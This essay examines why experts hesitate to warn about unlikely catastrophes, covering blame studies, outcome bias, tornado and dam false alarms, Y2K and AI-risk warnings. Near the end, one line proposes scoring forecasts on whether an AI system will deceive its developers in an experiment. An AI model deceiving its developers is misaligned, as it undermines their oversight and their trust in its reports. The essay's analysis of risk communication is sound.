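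V can also be zero. If someone warns that AI may kill everyone and is right, nobody will be left to give her credit. A successful warning may also remove the evidence that it was needed. If the town strengthens the dam and it holds, nobody can tell whether it would have failed otherwise. In some cases, even being right would bring blame. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists who studied the question found no significant risk. But *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that a physicist with private doubts could have expected colleagues to blame him for ruining the most exciting opportunity in a generation, whether he was right or wrong.

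Most people also care about their neighbours, so the formula describes only one influence on them. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that influence is.

### Imagined viruses, storms and AI disasters

The main evidence is *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. If the virus would kill two million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the vaccine is worth buying at any probability above 0.05%, which is a hundredth of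 the 5% in the study.

Half of the participants read that everyone would know who had given the warning, and the other half read that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the public group rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 on average, and the anonymous group at 5.25. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame made people less willing to warn, but the public group still leaned slightly towards warning on average. Someone who cared only about reputation would probably never warn publicly about a 5% risk.

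Caviola and colleagues then compared likely and unlikely dangers. They asked 539 Americans to imagine that they foresaw a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about a million in both cases. In the scenario, participants were going to warn the public under their own names, but could pay a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. On average, those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to pay (3.67 versus 3.24) and more afraid of being blamed (4.39 versus 3.65).

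The 381 people in China who answered a translated version were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they read about. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist society worry more about what others think. Fear of the authorities or different habits in using rating scales could also explain the difference.

The next participants, 498 elected local officials in the United States, imagined being the only person who knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue. The threat was either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million, and they could write about it in the local newspaper under their own name or anonymously. Caviola and colleagues report that the officials leaned more towards anonymity when the loss was unlikely. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely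 one. These averages fit the conclusion only if higher numbers meant a preference for signing. In that case, the average official leaned towards signing for both losses, and the difference was about a quarter of a point.

Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences to imagine warning about two risks from advanced AI, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but less severe. Both were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning about the unlikely risk, with an average of 3.56 compared with 2.96 for the likely one. Their warnings about AI would count most, but the result does not show that worry would keep them quiet.

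In the storm and revenue studies, the unlikely danger was also the more extreme one. Participants may have feared ridicule for talking about 100 million deaths more than they feared being wrong. The virus study avoids this problem because only anonymity varied, but it did not include a likely danger for comparison. A study that varied the probability but not the harm would separate the two fears, although the likelier danger would then also be more important to warn about.

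People were much more willing to warn about an unlikely danger when others had already done so, since they would not have to take the blame alone. Joining others helps in this way only if it reduces each person's blame more than their credit. Suppose ten people warn together. If each bears a tenth of the blame but would still get full credit, the probability of danger at which warning is worth the risk to their reputation falls from 50% to 9%. If they also divide the credit, it stays at 50%.

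Caviola and colleagues also ran a simulation in which experts disagreed about how likely a danger was. The most worried experts could speak first and make it easier for the next most worried to follow, much as rioters do in Granovetter's model, so a single warning could start a cascade. A public letter with many signatures may work similarly, because nobody who signs it is warning alone.

Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn. An astronomer who points out an approaching asteroid risks little if it misses, because anyone with a telescope could see that the danger was real. Someone who warns that AI may escape human control has to rely partly on forecasts and long arguments, so her listeners must trust her judgement and can blame it if the danger never comes.

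All of these participants were responding to imagined situations. Nobody actually gave up a quarter of their income, and few people who take online surveys have faced reporters after a false alarm. Real embarrassment may be worse than imagined, but a real expert may also feel a duty that a survey can't create.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a review of more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, including the Chernobyl and Fukushima nuclear accidents, and concludes that they came about in strikingly similar ways. There had been signs of danger, but people had concealed them or failed to pass them on. Fear of blame was one of more than thirty causes, along with pressure for short-term profit and bosses who didn't want bad news. Because the review covered only disasters, it can't show how often people kept quiet about a danger that never materialised.

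### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People who expect blame for a false alarm are probably right to expect it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people judge a decision partly by its result, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In one of their cases, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better if they read that the patient survived than if they read that he died. When asked, students said the outcome shouldn't affect such ratings, but it affected theirs anyway.

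This outcome bias especially harms the reputations of people who warn about unlikely dangers. A doctor who correctly recommends the heart operation looks right 92% of the time, while an engineer who correctly warns about a 2% danger looks wrong 98% of the time.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Caviola and colleagues found it in a sample of judges and lawyers, who thought a decision to warn was less justifiable if the danger did not occur. This is discouraging, because courts often have to decide after an event what someone should have done before it.

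Outcomes give listeners some evidence of whether a warner is reliable, since they seldom know how carefully she arrived at her figure. Suppose they think she is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist, and that the chance of disaster is 5% if she is reliable and 0.01% if she is an alarmist. If nothing happens, their confidence that she is reliable should fall from 50% to 48.7%. It falls so little because there is a 95% chance that nothing happens even if she is reliable. If the disaster does happen, the confidence of listeners who survive should rise to 99.8%.

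A fair audience would thus subtract about one point of trust for a false alarm and add about 50 for an accurate warning. With those figures for B and V, the threshold for someone who cares only about reputation is 2.5%, so a warner who believed her own figure of 5% would gain trust on average by speaking. The formula gives 50% only if the audience punishes a false alarm as heavily as it rewards an accurate warning.

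### The reputation trap

People who warn of a danger can also lose standing long before anyone knows whether they were right. When Huw Price was planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the dangers they wanted to study had a poor reputation. Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. They hoped Cambridge's name would make it respectable to find out which neglected dangers were serious.

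Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls the problem a "reputation trap". His main example is cold fusion. In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have found evidence of nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, at around room temperature. Other laboratories failed to repeat their results, and most scientists came to regard the field as pseudoscience. Price complains that these scientists now reason in a circle, because they ignore new positive results on the grounds that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and believe it is pseudoscience because of the failures in 1989. Anyone who looks at the new results with an open mind risks getting the same reputation. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory that reopened the question said that others who had tried had considered it "a career ender".

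The trap adds a cost K, which the warner pays on the day she speaks, whatever happens later. Her threshold then becomes

p > (B + K) / (B + V)

If credit and blame are equal and K is half as large as either, she gains by warning only when the probability of disaster is above 75%. If K is as large as V, she gains nothing by warning, even about a disaster that is certain.

Price accepts that reputation traps are usually useful because they keep scientists from wasting time. He objects to them where wrongly dismissing an idea would do much more harm than investigating it. For example, ignoring a real lead on clean energy could waste a generation of progress, which is far worse than wasting some money on a false one. He thinks the same is true of warnings about new technologies, which often have to rest on speculation and come from people at the edges of a field.

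Cold fusion is an awkward example, because so far the sceptics have mostly been right. In 2015 Price thought the field would soon be mainstream, partly because of promising reports about a reactor built by the engineer Andrea Rossi. In 2019 he lost his bets on Rossi and on another developer, Brillouin Energy, when three physicists judged that neither had shown cold fusion to be more likely than not. Google spent $10 million on research and found no sign of the heat that Fleischmann and Pons had reported.

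UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reported that packing more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, into palladium raised the rate of fusion by 15% on average, though without a net gain in energy. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that this doesn't vindicate the 1989 claims. He says the apparatus is more like a miniature particle accelerator than the original experiment, and uses over ten trillion times more energy than the fusion releases.

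Price replies to such points in advance by comparing the critics to reckless drivers, who are at fault even if they don't hit anyone. He thinks that, whether or not cold fusion is real, scientists should have asked how much harm it would do to dismiss it by mistake. This standard is fair, but scientists can't investigate everything, and Price himself says that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. An idea's bad reputation can be a good reason to spend little on it, but it is a much weaker reason to punish the few people who want to look at it.

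Price also wants scientists to stop using words like "crank" and "crackpot", which insult people without answering their arguments. He had a similar complaint about *Nature*'s 2023 editorial on AI, in which the editors called scientists' talk of a catastrophe "fearmongering" and suggested that it served the interests of technology companies.

### Why some experts understate and others exaggerate

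If scientists lose standing by making dramatic claims, we would expect their published forecasts to be too mild. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists' forecasts had been too mild. They found that scientists had underestimated some important effects of warming, and that overestimates were less common. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Their cases included predictions about the Arctic ozone layer and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

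However, Brysse and colleagues suggested that the cause might be scientific values such as restraint and dispassion. A scientist who holds these values may understate a danger even if she has no fear for her career. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) includes self-censorship among the possible reasons why worst cases are so difficult to write about, along with the difficulty of telling which ones are plausible.

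*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that reputation makes experts exaggerate instead. People punish an expert more harshly for calling something safe that then fails than for overestimating its risk, so experts protect themselves by giving high estimates. The paper rejects the defence that this is useful caution, because a cautious government can use an accurate estimate and still choose the safe option.

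Both accounts can be right, because experts differ in how much blame they would get for staying silent. If S is the blame for having said nothing before a disaster, the threshold becomes

p > B / (B + V + S)

An inspector who certified a dam as safe will face an inquiry if it fails, so her S may be very large. If V equals B and S is 198 times as large, her threshold for warning is 0.5%. If S is larger still, she will warn about dangers too unlikely to justify the $10 billion precaution. For a programmer at an AI company who doesn't work on safety, S is close to zero because nobody expected him to give a warning. We should therefore expect too many warnings from people who are officially responsible for a danger and too few from everyone else who notices it.

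### Speaking without embarrassment

Some people keep quiet to protect the reputation of a cause rather than their own. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace suspects that people who see real dangers from AI are scared to mention them in case a false alarm uses up credibility their movement will need later. Others warn about a milder danger than the one that worries them.

Nate Soares criticised this second habit in 2025, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners pick up a speaker's attitude to her own opinion, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously if she talks about it as an obvious and serious threat than if she seems ashamed of believing in it. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they thought. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran produce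 nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, which could begin in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks that mild proposals make people suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters believed that everyone might die, he argues, it was odd to ask for paperwork. He had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and demand stronger rules.

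After the governor vetoed the bill, one of its drafters, a friend of Soares, thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had never understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz described regulation as a handicap in competing with China, and J. D. Vance described it as a way for big companies to keep out new ones. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations equally well.

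His other evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. He recalls asking about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately was willing to endorse it publicly. These responses suggest that a blunt message can be well received in private, but that politicians still expect repeating it in public to harm them.

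Some critics agree that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed but doubt that they should all speak as strongly as Soares does. Someone can plainly state that they put the risk at 5%, but they can't honestly say that companies should just stop if they fear that a badly planned halt to AI development would make things worse. Critics also argue that a stronger version of SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and they struggle to think of any opponent it would have won over. They suspect that politicians have become more receptive because AI has become more capable, and that this would have happened without courageous warnings.

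Treating a claim as obvious can also annoy listeners who don't find it obvious. Soares accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash, and says he objects to what people say, not to their tone. But his claim about shame is partly about tone, and researchers could test it cheaply by having the same speakers give the same talk apologetically to some randomly chosen audiences and matter-of-factly to others.

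The closest evidence is about how confident advisers sound. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. A speaker can therefore give her view without apologising for it or exaggerating her confidence.

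### Making it easier to warn

Anonymity removes most of the blame, and the virus study suggests that more people would warn if they could do so anonymously. But Caviola and colleagues assured both groups that decision-makers would take their warnings seriously, which a real anonymous warner can't count on. Someone who receives an unsigned letter about a dam may not be able to tell whether it came from the dam's designer or from a neighbour with a grudge. Caviola and colleagues propose publishing a warner's arguments, evidence and expertise while keeping her name secret, which would require somebody trustworthy to check who she was.

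In a small field, anonymity may do little to hide who gave a warning. If only six people know about a fault, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it. Fear of looking foolish also discourages careless warnings, so an anonymous channel will probably receive more of those too.

Another proposal is for institutions to regularly ask their experts to list every danger they see, however speculative, with an estimate and a recommendation for each. An engineer who writes "2%" on a form that everyone has to fill in is only answering a question. The form also makes silence riskier, because an engineer who wrote "no concerns" will have to explain herself if the dam fails. Caviola and colleagues suggest this idea but don't test it. It looks more promising than anonymity because readers know who gave each estimate. The main risk is that the form becomes a formality, with hundreds of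 remote dangers on file that nobody has to read about.

Even without any such system, a warner can say how likely she thinks the danger is. In another of the *Crying wolf* studies, participants judged a person whose warning had not come true to be more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had stated the probability. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) similarly reports that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and ice that included a probability.

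A low probability can make a warning less believable from the start. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 policymakers to rate statements about warming over the next 75 years. In one version, the statements gave a 5% chance of at least 6.3°F and a 95% chance of at least 3.8°F. Both could come from the same forecast, so there is no obvious reason to trust one more, but the policymakers rated low-probability statements 0.28 standard deviations less credible. The gap was about the same among 308 judges and lawyers, and about twice as large among 201 doctors, who rated estimates of how much an exercise programme would shorten hospital stays.

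Climate scientists can get around this by quoting the 95% figure. Someone who fears a 5% chance of extinction can't, because "there is a 95% chance that AI won't kill everyone" sounds like reassurance. She may have to accept that stating the 5% chance makes her warning slightly less persuasive, even though it protects her reputation later.

People who warn about an unlikely risk can avoid hurting their reputation further by choosing their words carefully. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments on phrases that mean nearly the same thing. In one, 481 people in Britain took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean a chance of about 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who called a rise in temperature "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist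 said there was "a small possibility" of it.

In another experiment, people inferred more agreement among scientists from a numerical range or the phrase "a small probability" than from "unlikely". The wording did not affect how concerned people were in that experiment, but it had some effect in a later one. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer-game study in which people were less likely to leave an area when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

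The engineer should therefore tell the town that the dam has a 2% chance of failing, rather than that it is unlikely to fail. She could add that a repair that removes the danger is worth buying if it costs less than a fiftieth of the damage a flood would cause. She should also say that the dam will probably hold even if the town does nothing, so that nobody can later treat its survival as proof that she was wrong.

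## How audiences treat alarms that come to nothing

Suppose the engineer warns the town about the 2% risk, the town pays for an evacuation plan, and the dam holds. When she gives the same warning the next year, the residents have to decide how many such warnings they will tolerate before they stop listening.

### How many false alarms are worth bearing

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps shouting that a wolf is attacking when there isn't one, so the villagers ignore him when a real wolf comes. The boy was lying, but Katja Grace pointed out in 2026 that people now also use "crying wolf" for honest warnings if the harm never comes. She thinks a good lookout should give many false alarms. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a run up the hill, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real attack, because 100 runs are together as bad as losing the flock once.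 An alarm is therefore worth answering if the chance of a real attack is at least about 1%. If the villagers arrived soon enough to save the flock in only half of attacks, the limit would fall to 49 false alarms.

One reply to Grace is that the villagers may have less at stake than the shepherd. A lost flock might be 100 times as bad as a false alarm for him, but only ten times as bad for villagers who own none of the sheep. He will want to call them whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds about 1%, but they will want to come only when it exceeds about 9%. If he follows his own threshold, they will sensibly stop coming, even when there is a wolf. He could call less often, pay the villagers for their trouble, or ask one of them to check before the rest come.

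The same conflict can arise over AI. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations as part of the harm will accept far more false alarms than a voter who thinks mainly of her family and would lose her job under a moratorium.

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, an honest boy gives the odds with each warning. The villagers find no wolf on the first two days, decide he is an alarmist, and stay in bed on the third, when a wolf eats them all. The first two days had told them very little, since two 5% warnings in a row will both come to nothing about 90% of the time. It takes 14 such warnings before the chance of at least one wolf passes 50%. But one reader of the parable replied that people have good reason to ignore car alarms, because they go off so easily. Another suggested copying counter-terrorism officials, who agree in advance on a response to each level of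 alert. A 5% warning might then bring out one villager with a dog instead of the whole village.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. When the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal.

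Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, found the same pattern in data from 1998 to 2017. In their model, raising the false-alarm ratio from 70% to 80% increases casualties by about 6%. But a tornado causes 55% fewer casualties when it strikes after a warning, so forecasters who withhold warnings to protect their credibility could easily cause more casualties than they prevent.

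The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* suggests that American forecasters may have made roughly this trade, missing more tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms, a reduction in which Simmons sees merit. If forecasters warned about 60% of tornadoes instead of 75%, and the false-alarm ratio stayed the same, Cho and Kurdzo's figures imply about 14% more casualties per tornado, assuming the missed tornadoes were as dangerous as the others. The missed ones would probably be weaker, since forecasters warn about nearly all of the most violent tornadoes, so the increase would be smaller. Simmons and Sutter had concluded that trading detection against false alarms would make little difference to casualties.

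Neither casualty study observed people deciding whether to take shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. The odds of taking protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet people had little idea of the ratio, and the true figure did not predict their estimates of how often false alarms occurred. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false.

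It is odd that a false-alarm ratio people don't notice affects what they do. They may remember the inconvenience of false alarms without counting them, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way, such as having weaker storms. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, partly because most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no such effect.

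Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found no cry-wolf effect. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, who estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. The true rate did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. People said they felt much more relieved and grateful after a false alarm than during the warning, and no angrier. However, nearly all the counties surveyed had very high false-alarm rates, so the results are little guide to how people would behave if most warnings were accurate.

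Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the weather service less and were less willing to take shelter after a hypothetical warning. The study covered missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so a forecaster who stays silent to protect her credibility can still lose it if a tornado strikes without warning.

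Some people who seem to ignore warnings have nowhere to go. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in January 2017. Forecasters issued more than 25 warnings for the south of the state that day, and the residents still followed the storms closely, but many felt they could do little because they had no safe place to shelter. Most of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The interviews could not include anyone who ignored the warnings and died.

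False alarms therefore probably lead to some deaths, but many people keep responding to a system whose warnings are wrong three times out of four. This is evidence against the common belief that people stop listening to a warner after one false alarm.

### The sirens below the Tolt Dam

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies below the Tolt Dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town, and residents would have at most an hour to get out. In July 2020 the sirens went off, and a recorded message falsely announced that the dam had failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the roads jammed. Collienne Becker, a resident who couldn't get through, went home and waited in her driveway, expecting to drown.

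The dam was fine; a crew working on the warning system had set off the sirens by accident. Over the next four years, there were seven more false alarms. Valley Record's *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible* (2025) reports that during three of them the mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the hill where residents were supposed to gather and found nobody there. Another resident told KIRO 7, a local television station, that people now sit at home and wait to see whether an alarm is real.

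Waiting a few minutes to check may be sensible, but staying at home is harder to defend. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and the sirens give two false alarms a year. Each alarm then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real. If we value a life at $10 million and assume that anyone who stays will die in a real flood, leaving is worth about $500 per person per alarm, which is more than most people would want to be paid for walking to higher ground.

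Residents' reactions differed. The head of the town's senior centre said the first alarm had left her staff better prepared. Becker told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She also found its sound so distressing that she left town every Wednesday, when the city tested it.

In March 2024 the federal regulator told Seattle, which owns the dam, to look for alternatives to the sirens. The City of Seattle's *Tolt Early Warning System Independent Review* (2025) quotes the regulator's view that the frequent tests and false alarms had become "detrimental instead of beneficial". Seattle switched the sirens off the next month. But according to the City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready* (2025), Seattle reconnected them at the town's request, and the town held an evacuation drill with a full test that November. Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt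 Dam Early Warning System* reports that new sirens have since replaced all the old ones, and that audible tests now take place only once a year.

Carnation's residents may have lost trust faster than people in tornado country partly because their false alarm had a different cause. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, while 35% described a warning given without good reason. A tornado warning usually comes with a visible storm, but in Carnation nothing was wrong with the dam, and the residents were frightened by a mistake.

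Too much warning can also wear people out. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. At first people moved quickly to shelter, but by late summer 2022 the response had weakened considerably. The decline was about the same whether the recent false-alarm rate was above or below the median, but it was larger where people had spent longer under alert. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months would have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

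The comparison of false-alarm rates looked back at most two weeks, so people may still have been reacting to older false alarms. But the result suggests that constant warnings can weaken people's response for reasons other than inaccuracy. The response was about 50% stronger on days when the government also issued a special national warning, so people had not stopped caring about the danger.

### Precautions that look wasted

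Some alarms come to nothing because people acted on them. The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known case where people dispute whether this happened. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and correcting the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

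Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and other countries that had spent much less also had few problems, as did many small businesses and schools that had done almost nothing. Defenders of the effort reply that these countries depended less on old computer systems, and that everyone benefited when large software companies corrected their products. They also point to faults that people missed. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome.

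Both sides of the Y2K debate have a point. The comparison with countries that spent little suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, because many faults could have been fixed cheaply after they appeared. But waiting for faults to appear would be a poor way to run a bank or a power station. The fault was also real, and engineers could demonstrate it by setting a computer's clock forward.

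Without a test like that, people have to look for a comparison, such as a similar dam that nobody repaired. AI has no such comparison, because there is no second Earth on which companies ignore the warnings. If governments regulate AI strictly and nothing terrible happens, people will be able to argue for decades about whether the rules prevented a disaster or were never needed.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

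The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. At first the company released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It gave no probability for any of these harms. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure it was right, but newspapers reported that the system might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

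GPT-2 did little visible harm. The kind of misuse OpenAI had feared came later, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that covert propaganda campaigns, including some from Russia and China, had used its models to write posts and comments, apparently without gaining much of an audience. Since OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 could threaten human survival, the episode is poor evidence about warnings of extinction.

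Another possible example is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization. Companies went on to train much more powerful systems, and civilization survived. Because the letter gave no probability or date for a catastrophe, this outcome doesn't refute it, but the signatories can't claim that events have proved them right either.

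Grace says that several people have asked her whether safety advocates cried wolf about an earlier GPT model, and that she doesn't know of anyone who did. But she was relying on memory, not a proper search, and so many people write about AI that somebody probably did predict disaster from a particular model. She also regrets her urge to deny the charge, because denying it implies that even one false alarm would be shameful. Someone who had given GPT-4 a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would still have expected its release to be harmless.

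### Scoring a warner's record

People still need some way to catch a real alarmist, who could otherwise excuse every failed warning by saying that it was only a small chance. Grace's answer is to collect many of a person's forecasts and score them. A common method is the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

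If five out of 100 separate dangers turn into disasters, a careful warner who gave each danger a 5% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better). An alarmist who gave each a 50% chance scores much worse, at 0.25. Someone who dismissed every danger as impossible scores 0.05, nearly as well as the careful warner, despite missing all five disasters.

A useful comparison is therefore what following each person's advice would have cost. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. The careful warner's followers would buy all 100 precautions for 100 units, while the dismissive forecaster's followers would lose 500 units in disasters. If each precaution cost 10 units instead, the careful warner's 5% would be too low to justify any of them. Her followers would buy none and lose 500 units in disasters, while the alarmist's followers would spend 1,000 on precautions.

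Scoring is much less useful for an event that can happen only once. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another at 0.1%, we learn almost nothing about who is right from a single year without one. If they gave the same two figures for each of a series of separate dangers, about 60 would have to come to nothing before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Sixty warnings about the same AI model wouldn't count as 60 separate tests, because they would probably all prove right or wrong together.

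A practical substitute is to score people on smaller forecasts with deadlines, such as when an AI system will first pass a given test or whether one will deceive its developers in a particular experiment. This would identify people who are usually wrong about AI. But a person can be good at predicting test results and still be wrong about extinction, since the two require different knowledge.

Successful precautions also make it hard to judge a warner's track record. The warner should forecast what would happen if nobody acted, but once people act, nobody can check that forecast.

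### When the warning does the harm

Some critics say warnings about AI do damage even if nobody acts on them. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, argues in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from the field. He cites some high school students who said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and didn't want to be part of that. He also fears that frightened politicians will pass laws that slow useful research.

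Ng doesn't say how many students felt this way or whether any changed their plans. They were taking courses designed by a company in which his investment fund has a stake. He suspects that people who warn about AI have a financial interest in spreading fear, but AI investors also have a financial interest in calming it. More importantly, discouraging students does harm only if the fear is exaggerated. If the danger is real, a student who decides to avoid building such systems, or to work on making them safe, may have made a good choice. Ng's complaint that the arguments he heard were too vague to disprove is stronger, because nobody can check a vague warning against what later happens.

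Others worry about panic. Grace recalls discussing the coming pandemic with a friend in a taxi in early 2020. The friend wanted to keep their voices down so as not to scare the driver, despite believing the virus endangered all three of them. Grace asks why the driver shouldn't have known too. She sees the same attitude in people who seem to worry mainly that the public will be too alarmed when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. Grace accepts that frightened people may buy too much toilet paper or support bad policies, but thinks it is much worse if people do nothing because nobody told them.

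Research on disasters mostly supports her. Since the 1950s, sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli have found that people in danger look for their families, ask others what is going on and often help strangers. They seldom flee blindly or trample one another. Most people who escaped the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 walked down the stairs in an orderly way.

In January 2018 people in Hawaii received an official alert on their phones that a ballistic missile was on its way. The correction came 38 minutes later. Nautilus reports that in the meantime people called their relatives, talked to neighbours in driveways and searched for information online, and a few went to the beach to drink wine. One person surveyed afterwards said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more prepared for the next alert.

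People can respond to a warning calmly and still do the wrong thing. During the 2023 wildfires on Maui, officials did not sound the island's sirens, partly because they feared that residents would go uphill into greater danger. Many people never received the phone alerts that officials sent instead. Including clear instructions in a warning would reduce the risk of a wrong response, but it is harder to know what to tell people to do about AI.

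Fear can also help cause the harm people are afraid of. A sound bank may fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Warnings about AI may have had a similar effect, because telling people that a technology could become powerful enough to end the world also implies that it could be very valuable. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics, and the companies might well have grown just as fast without Yudkowsky. But people who warn about AI have more reason to worry about attracting investors than about starting a panic.

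## What warners lose, and how sacrifice affects their credibility

Suppose the engineer who gives the old dam a 2% chance of failing works for the company that owns it. If she warns the town, she risks blame for a false alarm, and the company can also fire her, withhold her bonus or make it hard for her to find another job. But the town will notice what she has given up, and may believe her more because of it.

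### How often employers punish whistleblowers

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger, usually at the organization where they work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

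At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. The evidence on three others was unclear, so the figure could be as high as 67%. Harassment was the most common form, affecting at least 27%, and at least 20% unjustly lost their jobs. Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half the sample and made little difference to roughly a third, while at least 17% ended up better off.

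The rate is even higher in corporate fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases that a named employee exposed, the employee lost their job, resigned under pressure or had to accept significantly different duties.

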